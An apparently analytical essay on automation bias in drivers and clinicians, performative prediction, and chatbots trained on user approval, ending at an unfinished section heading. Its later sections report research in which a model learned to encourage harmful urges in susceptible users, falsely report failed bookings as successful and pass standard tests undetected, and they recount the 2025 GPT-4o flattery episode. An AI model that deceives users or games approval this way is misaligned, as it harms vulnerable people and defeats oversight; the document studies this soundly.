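The video recordings suggest that the drivers did not become more attentive, although the escalations, lockouts and length of the alerts alone would suggest that they did. Around the alerts that did not escalate, the share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth. The share they spent on other activities, such as using a phone or eating, rose by 9 points. Drivers who let go of the wheel again after an alert did so about a second sooner.

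The 26% rise in alerts probably understates the change. Alerts to drivers with no hands on the wheel rose from roughly 52 to 189 per 1,000 miles, while alerts to drivers who already had a hand on it fell from about 210 to 142. These figures combine the first and last rows of the table and are rough because the video was unusable for many alerts.

The alerts became shorter, which IIHS describes as drivers responding faster. But drivers whose hands were off the wheel took just as long to put one back, 2.77 seconds in week 1 and 2.81 in week 4. They may have only become better at silencing the alert. Most did so by nudging the steering wheel, occasionally with a knee, and some turned a scroll wheel instead. None of this required looking at the road. The message also drew their eyes away from the road because it appeared on the central screen. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before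 an alert that didn't escalate and 56% of the time during it.

Around these alerts, looks down or over the shoulder increased by 9 percentage points, but looks at the central screen fell by 8. The total time with eyes off the road may therefore have barely changed, which weakens the evidence that drivers looked away more.

### Shorter lapses, less attention

Drivers can respond to alerts sooner while paying less attention overall. Suppose a new driver stops paying attention four times an hour, for 30 seconds each time, and often gets an escalated alert. A month later, the driver has learned how long the car waits before escalating the alert, and now has 12 lapses an hour, each lasting 15 seconds and ending with a nudge of the wheel. The average lapse has halved and escalations have stopped, but the total time spent inattentive has risen from two minutes an hour to three.

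This isn't necessarily more dangerous, because one long lapse may be worse than two short ones. IIHS acknowledges that the effect on safety is hard to measure. But the nudge is now weaker evidence that the driver is paying attention. In the first few days, drivers may respond because the alert has brought their attention back to the road, but after a month they may do it out of habit.

Pnina Gershon, one of the MIT researchers, calls such moves "check behaviors", according to the MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics. Drivers can also learn to get around a camera by glancing at the road just long enough to reset a countdown like BlueCruise's.

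The lockouts did seem to discourage long lapses, which fell from nine in the first week to four, two and then one. But one driver accounted for 12 of the 16, so the decline mostly reflects that person's behavior. Mueller and colleagues suggest that a car could escalate sooner for a driver who repeatedly triggers alerts, instead of letting the driver start afresh after every nudge.

Besides using a small sample, the researchers analyzed behavior only during alerts and in the ten seconds before and after them, so they can't say how attentive the drivers were over whole trips. The drivers were also getting used to both an unfamiliar car and Autopilot, and a month may be too short for their habits to settle.

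### Three groups with Volvo's Pilot Assist

In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) studied 29 people who each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist system steered and controlled speed but required hands on the wheel. Volvo updated the software twice during the research, so the researchers split the drivers into groups of 10 (A), 10 (B) and 9 (C). The table shows the share of highway driving time they spent on distracting tasks that needed their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

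| Group and period | Distracted when driving manually | Distracted with Pilot Assist | Hours with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 1.6 |
| A, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B, weeks 1–2 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 2.4 |
| B, weeks 3–4 | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C, weeks 1–2 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.0 |
| C, weeks 3–4 | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

According to IIHS's summary, all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it, though for groups A and B this was true only in the second half of the month. At first, those two groups were less distracted with the system on, perhaps because they didn't yet trust it.

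The later rise fits the idea that people grow complacent, but it is based on very little driving. Group B's 24.7% comes from a total of about 36 minutes with Pilot Assist across ten people, and nearly all of that 24.7% was eating, grooming and similar tasks rather than phone use. Group A's rise was not statistically significant.

Group C used the system far more and was distracted about a third of the time from the start. These drivers also had the newest version, whose warnings to hold the wheel escalated with color and sound. Their distraction doesn't prove that the new warnings failed, because the researchers had recruited them for frequent highway driving and trained them with more emphasis on the system's benefits.

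Drivers also chose when to switch Pilot Assist on. If a driver turns it on because they want to eat, the system is blamed for a distraction that might have happened anyway.

Other field data show the same pattern. *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?* (Klauer, Dunn and colleagues) found that drivers did other tasks more often, and for more of the time, when partial automation was on than when it was available but off. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute found that experienced users of such systems were almost twice as likely to drive distracted when the systems were on. These data come from older systems too. A larger study could help with both problems. *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2025) announced an analysis of more than 230 drivers, each observed for up to 18 months,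 which will also examine whether drivers switch the automation on when they plan to do something else.

Crash records don't yet show that partial automation makes up for the lost attention. IIHS (2024) found little evidence that it prevents crashes, and in June 2026 its head of vehicle research, Jessica Jermakian, told Motor1 that the institute still saw no benefit from adaptive cruise control and lane centering (*The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*). These findings are not evidence of extra crashes. The automation may prevent some crashes while distraction causes others, or both effects may be small.

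### Systems that let the driver steer too

Some cars switch off steering assistance when the driver turns the wheel slightly, while others keep assisting as the driver adjusts the car's position in the lane. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes an online survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation. Ford's and Nissan's systems allowed this shared steering, while Tesla's and General Motors' did not.

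The owners watched videos filmed from the driver's seat and said what they would do. In one, the car was about to pass a pickup whose trailer had been weaving in and out of its lane. Owners whose cars allowed shared steering were 48% less likely than the other owners to say they would drive past with no hands on the wheel. When the trailer stayed steady but touched the lane line, they were 40% less likely.

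Mueller, who led the survey, plausibly suggests that people hesitate to intervene if they will then have to reactivate the system. Drivers are fully free to steer in either kind of car, but steering is more trouble in the kind where they must turn the system back on afterward.

The owners answered the survey at a computer, already watching the road scene, so their answers can't show whether a driver reading a message would look up in time. The owners also chose their cars, so Ford and Nissan buyers might be more cautious to begin with. But both sets of owners gave similar answers about keeping their hands on the wheel on an empty road and differed only when there was a hazard, which counts against that explanation. Even so, shared steering doesn't guarantee attention. Ford's BlueCruise, the system in the two fatal crashes described earlier, allows shared steering.

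### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Researchers can safely give doctors wrong advice when the patients are invented or from past cases, whereas testing faulty automation on drivers on a public road would be dangerous. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

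Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received the flawed set. The two groups' first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages probably understate the effect of wrong advice, because only three of the six recommendations in the flawed set were wrong. If both groups did equally well on the other three cases, wrong advice lowered the share of correct first choices by about 29 percentage points in the cases where it appeared.

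All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The training wasn't enough, though it may have helped; the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The doctors were free to ignore the advice, and about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

The trial also had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that made this comparison. They were significantly less accurate with incorrect AI advice than without AI.

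A run of good advice may make people especially vulnerable to later mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

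If radiologists caught errors at those rates in practice and the system erred in 5% of cases, inexperienced readers would miss an error in 4% of cases and very experienced readers in 2.7%. Real systems may err less often than the one tested, which could make each error harder to spot.

Some of this deference has little to do with AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice lowered participants' accuracy whether or not it was labeled as AI.

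### Explanations and citations

An explanation of an AI's advice might help a doctor spot bad advice, or it might make the advice more convincing. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

Showing people the AI's step-by-step reasoning may work better. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Those who saw its step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. Neither a diagnosis with little or no explanation nor a ranked list of five possible diagnoses significantly improved accuracy.

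Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the model's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct its errors, but their figures for wrong diagnoses give this only limited support. Radiologists who saw wrong step-by-step reasoning repeated the model's wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time. With the plain diagnosis, they did so 25% to 31% of the time, depending on whether the short accompanying text was correct. The rate was much higher with the ranked list, at 63% to 80%.

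Some of the improvement may have come from the model's higher accuracy when it reasoned step by step, which was 80%, compared with 75% when it gave the plain diagnosis. When the researchers looked only at cases where all three outputs were right or all three were wrong, the step-by-step format made no significant difference. The format still did better in an analysis that adjusted for whether the output was correct. The experiment included only four wrong step-by-step diagnoses, too few to settle the question.

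Citations can make wrong advice harder to reject. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and decided whether to change their own. This trial used the system's own mistakes, unlike the trials with planted errors.

When a physician was right and the system was wrong, whether the sources seemed to support the system mattered most. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no supporting source, but in only 8 of 23 when they judged that at least one source supported the wrong answer. The physicians made these judgments themselves, so some may have found a source supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. The numbers are also small. Still, asking physicians to check the sources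 won't protect them if they misread a source as support for a wrong answer.

### Better decisions despite missed errors

The same physicians were more accurate overall with the AI system, improving from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. *AI Consilium* reports that clinicians using language models outperform clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis, although the size of the effect varies and publication bias may inflate it. In an early randomized trial of GPT-4, there was no significant improvement, but in a 2026 randomized trial, doctors improved whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs.

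Doctors also don't always adopt what a system suggests. In a trial described in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't. This suggests that the physicians weren't copying the chatbot's assessments, but it also means that the chatbot had no detectable influence on their decisions, good or bad.

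A low rate of catching errors can also make reliance look more harmful than it is. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without a very accurate model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%), and in 93 of those (1.8% of all readings) the pathologist's diagnosis matched its mistake. The pathologists therefore caught at most 27 of the 120 errors. But in 81 of the 93, the diagnosis made without the model was also wrong. In the other 12, a correct diagnosis became incorrect when the pathologist used the model. Across all readings, more diagnoses improved with the model than got worse.

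The formula for uncaught errors also leaves out good advice that people reject. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the system was right and the physician initially wrong in 171 decisions. Physicians adopted the correct answer in 110 of these but not in the other 61, more than twice the 23 cases in which they changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Such rejections may help explain why, in the 2026 trial, doctors working with the AI did no better than the AI alone. Training that made the 46 physicians distrust all of the system's advice might have prevented some of the 23 wrong changes, but it would also have put the 110 corrections at risk.

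## When predictions change the behavior they are trained on

The drivers who learned to silence Autopilot's alerts were adapting to software that stayed the same. Developers retrain some other systems on what people did while using them. Such a system acts on a prediction, its action changes what people do, and the developers then train it on that changed behavior to make its next predictions.

### Errors that shrink and errors that grow

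Whether this loop corrects a mistake or enlarges it depends on how much of the error each round passes on to the next. In the simplest case,

error(t+1) = k × error(t),

where t counts the rounds of retraining. Starting from an error of 10, k = 0.5 gives 5 and then 2.5, while k = 1.2 gives 12 and then 14.4. After ten rounds the first error is about 0.01 and the second is about 62.

Suppose hospital software predicts what percentage of its reminders a doctor will act on, and displays them more prominently when the prediction is higher. The percentage the doctor acts on is 20 plus half the predicted percentage. If the software predicts 40%, the doctor acts on 40%, so the prediction is right. If it predicts 50%, the doctor acts on 45%. The software retrains and predicts 45%, and the doctor then acts on 42.5%. Each retraining halves the prediction's distance from 40%, from 10 points to 5 and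 then to 2.5.

A second doctor is more easily swayed by the display. Each extra point in the prediction raises this doctor's rate by 1.2 points, and the prediction and the rate again match at 40%. A prediction of 50% leads to a rate of 52%, then 54.4%. A prediction of 30% leads to 28%, then 25.6%, and eventually zero. The same doctor can end up looking diligent or negligent, depending on the direction of the software's first mistake. Checking the software's accuracy would show only a small error at first, because a prediction of 30% is two points from the 28% that follows.

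### When retraining settles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely.

They study a developer who repeatedly fits a model to the latest data, puts it to use, and collects the data that result. Fitting means choosing the model with the lowest loss, a penalty for wrong predictions. A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model again. Under certain conditions, each round multiplies the model's distance from the stable point by at most

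k = εL/γ.

The sensitivity ε is the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The smoothness L is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the data shift by one unit. The curvature γ is the least that the loss bends upward around its lowest point. (Perdomo and colleagues write L as β, but it has nothing to do with the rationality parameter.)

The formula comes from following two models through one round of retraining. If the models are a distance d apart, the data they produce differ by at most εd, which changes the slope of the loss by at most Lεd. The more sharply the loss curves, the less this moves its minimum. With curvature γ, the minimum moves by at most Lεd/γ. The new models are therefore at most εL/γ times as far apart as the old ones.

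Retraining settles if k is below 1, which means that people's sensitivity to the model must be small relative to the curvature of the loss (ε < γ/L). If the reminder software's loss is the squared error, L and γ are both 2, so k equals ε, which is 0.5 for the first doctor and 1.2 for the second.

A k above 1 doesn't prove that errors will grow, because the formula gives only an upper limit. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to settle if any of their conditions is broken. But *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) makes a different assumption about how the data respond to the model, and proves that retraining can then settle even when the loss is not bowl-shaped, as it typically isn't for neural networks.

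Some loops never settle because a small change in a prediction can cause a sudden change in how people respond. Suppose a clinic phones every patient it considers at least 50% likely to miss an appointment, and patients come if they are called and forget if they are not. The software predicts that they will forget, so the clinic calls and they come. After retraining, it predicts that they will come, so nobody calls and they forget. Perdomo and colleagues describe a mathematical version of this case, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps are common when people act on a threshold. The clinic would do best to keep calling, although its predictions of missed appointments would then always be wrong.

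### Why a stable point can be a bad one

Stability means only that a model fits the data it helps to produce. The first doctor settles at acting on 40% of the reminders, but would act on 70% if the software displayed them as prominently as it does when it predicts 100%. At 40% the predictions are correct, so retraining never makes the display more prominent.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case in which the only stable model is the worst one by the developer's own measure, with the highest possible loss. Retraining treats the latest data as fixed, so it doesn't account for the better data that a different model would produce. In one version of the example, k is 0.75 and each round of retraining brings the developer closer to the worst model. However, Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable models lie near the best one when people respond weakly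 enough to predictions.

In medicine, a stable risk score could leave a patient undertreated. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. If doctors treat in proportion to the score, the score might settle at 30%, prompting a milder treatment that leaves the patient's risk at 30%.

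### Accurate predictions that harm patients

A model can do harm without being retrained, and that harm can make it look more accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumor is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now withholding it from the patients who would benefit more.

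The table shows invented figures for 100 patients of each kind. The model predicts that those with slow-growing tumors will survive six months and the others won't.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumors treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumors | 70 | 70 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumors | 40 | 20 |
| All survivors | 110 | 90 |
| Correct predictions | 130 (65%) | 150 (75%) |
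| AUC | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The AUC measures how well a model separates two groups. Here it is the probability that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, counting ties as half. Both measures improve because 20 more patients die within six months, as the model predicted.

The model predicts patients' outcomes, but its predictions can change those outcomes by influencing clinicians' decisions. The hospital's records date from when every patient got radiotherapy, so the 40% survival rate for fast-growing tumors holds only while doctors keep treating them. If doctors stop treatment because of a poor forecast, they lower the patient's chance of survival.

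Checking the model's calibration instead would reveal the change. A model is calibrated if outcomes happen as often as it predicts, and this one would predict 40% survival for a group in which only 20% now survive. But a helpful model can also lose its calibration. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model in their setup is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, either the doctors treat the same patients as before or the changes in treatment made no difference to outcomes.

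*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a helpful model that looks inaccurate. The model predicts that a patient's blood pressure will soon drop, and staff prevent the drop with fluids and medication. Suppose 60 of 100 flagged patients would have had a drop without treatment, and treatment prevents 40 of those. The model predicted 60 drops and only 20 happened, so it seems to overestimate the risk. If a hospital withdrew it for inaccuracy, staff would no longer prevent the other 40.

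Retraining can make a harmful prediction permanent. Balcarcel and colleagues also imagine a model that helps decide who gets ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. It predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. Doctors don't offer ECMO below 10%, so these patients die, and the retrained model predicts 0%. Even if ECMO improves, the hospital's records won't show that it could now save such patients.

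The original error could be small. If the true survival rate with ECMO was 12%, the model was wrong by three points, but that put its prediction on the wrong side of the threshold, so the hospital stopped collecting the evidence that would have corrected it.

The radiotherapy and ECMO cases are thought experiments, but doctors do use similar scores, including one for small cell lung cancer that is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that probably won't help. In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, harmful models could look better after deployment even when treatment effects were not extreme. Their proofs cover only two groups of patients and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one, so they don't show how often this happens in practice.

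### Training on simulated approval

Developers can train a chatbot on its users' approval, such as thumbs-up clicks, as a proxy for whether its replies helped. If users tend to approve of replies that agree with them, training makes the chatbot agree more often, and the next round of ratings comes from conversations with that version.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training, on feedback from users played by other language models. In each round, they trained it toward replies that users had liked and away from those they had disliked, then collected new conversations. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging simulated therapy clients to act on harmful urges. In another setting, its booking tool failed, but users couldn't see this and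 disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

At first, all the simulated therapy clients rewarded encouragement. The researchers then changed the mix so that only 2% did, while the other 98% rewarded sound advice. The model learned to recognize the susceptible users from their background descriptions. It encouraged harmful behavior in them and behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else. The model also did this when the descriptions did not say these users were gullible.

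Treating susceptible users differently from everyone else gets more approval than giving all users the same kind of reply, so training favors it. This behavior is also hard to detect. If 2% of users were susceptible and the model gave harmful replies to 90% of them and nobody else, only 1.8% of all users would get one. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as before training.

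Williams and colleagues tried adding ordinary safety examples to the training data, but this helped little in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. But in the booking task, the model stopped lying and started talking users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

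The experiment used simulated users, and the researchers designed the susceptible ones to reward harmful replies. It shows that a model can learn during training to identify such people if they exist, but not how many real people rate chatbots this way.

### What real people prefer

This problem has occurred in real products. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it was too flattering. But people's preference for agreement appears to be modest on average. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human judgments. In Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two replies, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 28.4% of comparisons and less agreeable in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. The gap was 10.6 points among paid crowdworkers in another collection and 1.5 points in Community Alignment,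 which gathered judgments from people in five countries.

People often preferred agreement when the user was right, which is harmless. When the user made an invalid moral claim, the gap in favor of the more agreeable reply was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. Whom developers ask, and how, may therefore determine whether training rewards agreement with a mistaken user. These figures rely on a language model's judgments of the claims and replies, which matched human reviewers' judgments about 92% of the time.

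Flattery also has sources other than approval. On several tests in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), it was already common before developers trained models on preferences, and that training added at most a modest amount. Some of it appeared earlier, when developers trained the models to imitate example replies. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that models trained only to predict text rarely dropped an answer when a user objected, but every model with further training did drop answers.

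A chatbot can also become more agreeable without any new training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. The profiles described invented people, so the study didn't measure how real users react.

### How agreement can strengthen a false belief

Even when nobody retrains the chatbot, a feedback loop can form through the user's beliefs. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who starts by giving a 50% chance to each answer to a question such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round, the user voices one of the two opinions, with a probability equal to their current belief in it. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the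 truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. An agreeable one makes whatever claim best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, even if the claim is false.

The user updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, as an ideal reasoner would, but assumes the chatbot is impartial. Each supporting claim therefore multiplies the odds of the opinion by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. One claim raises a 50% belief to 60%, five raise it to 88%, and twelve raise it above 99%. A user who is 60% sure of something false will voice it 60% of the time and get more support for it each time.

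The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each setting and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It became more common as the share of agreeable replies rose, reaching half of all conversations when every reply was agreeable. Always-agreeable replies contained no information about the truth, so the user was as likely to become certain of the false answer as of the true one.

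Chandra and colleagues also tested a chatbot that made random claims regardless of what the user had said. It misled some users too, but significantly fewer than the agreeable chatbot with the same share of unreliable replies. Its errors did less damage because the chatbot did not become more likely to support a false claim when a user started to believe it.

Requiring the agreeable chatbot to be truthful helped but did not solve the problem, because it could still select which true evidence to report. With two pieces of evidence, at least one supports the false answer 64% of the time, so the chatbot could report such evidence that often, whereas an impartial chatbot would report it only 40% of the time.

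Warning users also helped. In another version, the user knew that the chatbot might be agreeable and estimated how often it was. False certainty became much rarer, but when 10% to 50% of the replies were agreeable, it was still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the user could usually tell that the chatbot was unreliable. A chatbot that selected true facts misled warned users more than one that made things up, probably because the selection was harder to detect.

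In the first version, the user's model of the chatbot is misspecified because it leaves out the possibility of flattery. The warned user's model includes that possibility, but the user can still be misled, so careful reasoning is not a complete defense. The simulated users learn about the question only from the chatbot, while real people can ask a friend or read something else, which could protect them better than the simulation suggests. But real people can also reason less carefully than the simulated users, which could make them easier to mislead.

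The evidence about real users is mostly individual cases. Chandra and colleagues cite press reports that the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 people who became convinced of outlandish beliefs after long chatbot conversations. One was Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe and cut ties with his family. Torres eventually suspected that the chatbot was flattering him, but the episode continued, which is consistent with the simulation of warned users. Such reports show that these episodes happen, but without a comparison group they can't show how common the episodes are or how much the chatbot's agreement contributes to them.

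### What breaks the loop

One way to break the loop is to measure outcomes independently of the prediction. For the radiotherapy model, this would mean comparing how many patients survive with and without it, regardless of how accurate it looks. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which clinicians can use a model. If each group of clinicians treated 200 patients like those in the table, 90 would survive with the model and 110 without it. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that these trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

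A model can also predict a patient's outcome separately for each possible treatment. It could show, for example, that patients with fast-growing tumors do badly without radiotherapy and better with it. But it needs either data from randomized trials or records that include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and few hospitals can be sure their records are that complete.

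For a chatbot, some independent outcomes are easy to check. A developer could look up whether a booking exists before counting the user's approval as a success. Checking whether advice about a marriage was good is much harder, because it could take months of follow-up and require users to share private information.

Another option is to leave some people unaffected by the prediction. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. If doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, fewer of them develop the condition, and a model retrained on their records will underestimate the risk for similar women. The researchers propose retraining the model only on a holdout set, a random group of women whose doctors treat them without a score.

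Women in the holdout set don't benefit from the score, so some may miss aspirin that would have helped them. In an illustration with 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best size for this set was about 10,300, or 2.6%. A smaller set would make the next score less accurate for everyone else. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that not having a holdout set can be the less ethical choice, because the whole population then gets a worse score. The same principle applies to showing doctors a random sample of the warnings that software would otherwise hide.

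Instead of creating a holdout set, developers could give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions may have influenced. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests this for decisions about whether treatment is worth continuing, but acknowledges that the model then has less data to learn from. This method also requires hospitals to record which decisions a prediction influenced.

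Developers can also train chatbots on feedback other than the user's approval. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid reviewer who will rate its reply, so it can't adapt to that person's weaknesses. But reviewers cost money and may not know what the user needed. They can also favor agreement themselves, as the crowdworkers in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data did.

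An automated judge is cheaper, but its instructions can cause the same problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues identified values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that were likely to make a judge favor agreement. They then trained a small model with judges told either to emphasize or to play down these values. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher with the judges told to emphasize them.

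## How errors shared by many users are found and corrected

When training makes a chatbot with millions of users too agreeable, they all get the same fault at once. Doctors also make mistakes about patients, but different doctors make different ones. A shared fault can do much more harm in the worst case, though it can also be easier to find and correct.

### The same average, a different worst case

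Suppose a service has N users and a probability p of misjudging each user on a given day. The expected number of misjudged users per day is Np, whether the errors are independent or shared. With 10,000 users and a probability of 0.01, that is 100 users a day.

Suppose a service has N = 10,000 users and each day misjudges each of them with probability p = 0.01. If the errors are independent, each user adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the daily number of people misjudged, for a total of Np(1 − p), or 99. The standard deviation is about 10, so on nearly every day the service misjudges between 70 and 130 people. If the error is fully shared, the service misjudges either everybody or nobody. The number misjudged is then N times a single yes-or-no event, so the variance is N²p(1 − p), or 990,000, and the standard deviation is about 995. The service misjudges no one on 99 days out of 100 and all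 10,000 users on the other day.

Most real errors lie somewhere in between. If the errors of any two users have a correlation of ρ, the variance is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

A correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 10 to 100.

The larger swings matter when people can correct only so many errors at a time. If the service's staff can correct 200 errors a day, they will almost never fall behind when errors are independent, but a shared error leaves 9,800 people without help on the bad day.

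An error shared by many users is easier to notice than independent errors because it produces many similar complaints at once. Suppose 1% of affected users complain. If independent errors affect 100 users a day, staff receive about one complaint a day, each about something different, and may blame the user. If a shared error affects 10,000 users in one day, staff receive about 100 complaints about the same thing, and one correction fixes it for everybody. This advantage disappears if users don't recognize the error or if they like it.

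### An update that users liked

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update was an error of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its chat models with several reward signals, which rate qualities such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

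Changes that are harmless alone can together make a flattering reply score higher than an honest one. In an invented example, the honest reply scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while the flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.8. If one change gives user approval 30% of the total weight, the honest reply still wins, by 0.85 to 0.66. If a second change adds another 30%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.70, a problem a developer would miss by testing each change alone.

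Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on standard sets of test questions, with generally good results, and gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but they did not report flattery. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive response from users, a decision it later called wrong. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already had a section on avoiding sycophancy.

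A larger user trial would probably not have helped. The trial measured things such as clicks and which replies users preferred, and training had already pushed the model toward replies that get clicks. If 55% of people prefer a flattering reply, a trial with 100,000 users would confirm a preference that a trial with 100 might leave in doubt, but it wouldn't show whether the flattery was good for anyone. The testers' vague unease was better evidence because they were comparing the model with what OpenAI wanted it to do.

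### Five days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. It expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it. Users soon noticed, and VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

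OpenAI corrected the error quickly because users could see and share the replies, and because it ran the model on systems it controlled and still had the old version. But the rollback could not undo what people had already done on the chatbot's advice. OpenAI said the update had fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behavior block a release even when user trials look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, offer some users an early trial, and publish known limitations with each update. In its first account of the episode, it said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

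These promises date from the week of the rollback, so they are not evidence that the new process works. OpenAI had seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Later research suggests that this problem persisted across the industry. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in 2026 that models given a profile of the user agreed inappropriately more often. A release test that uses only conversations without memory or a user profile would miss this effect.

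### Crashes the manufacturer did not know about

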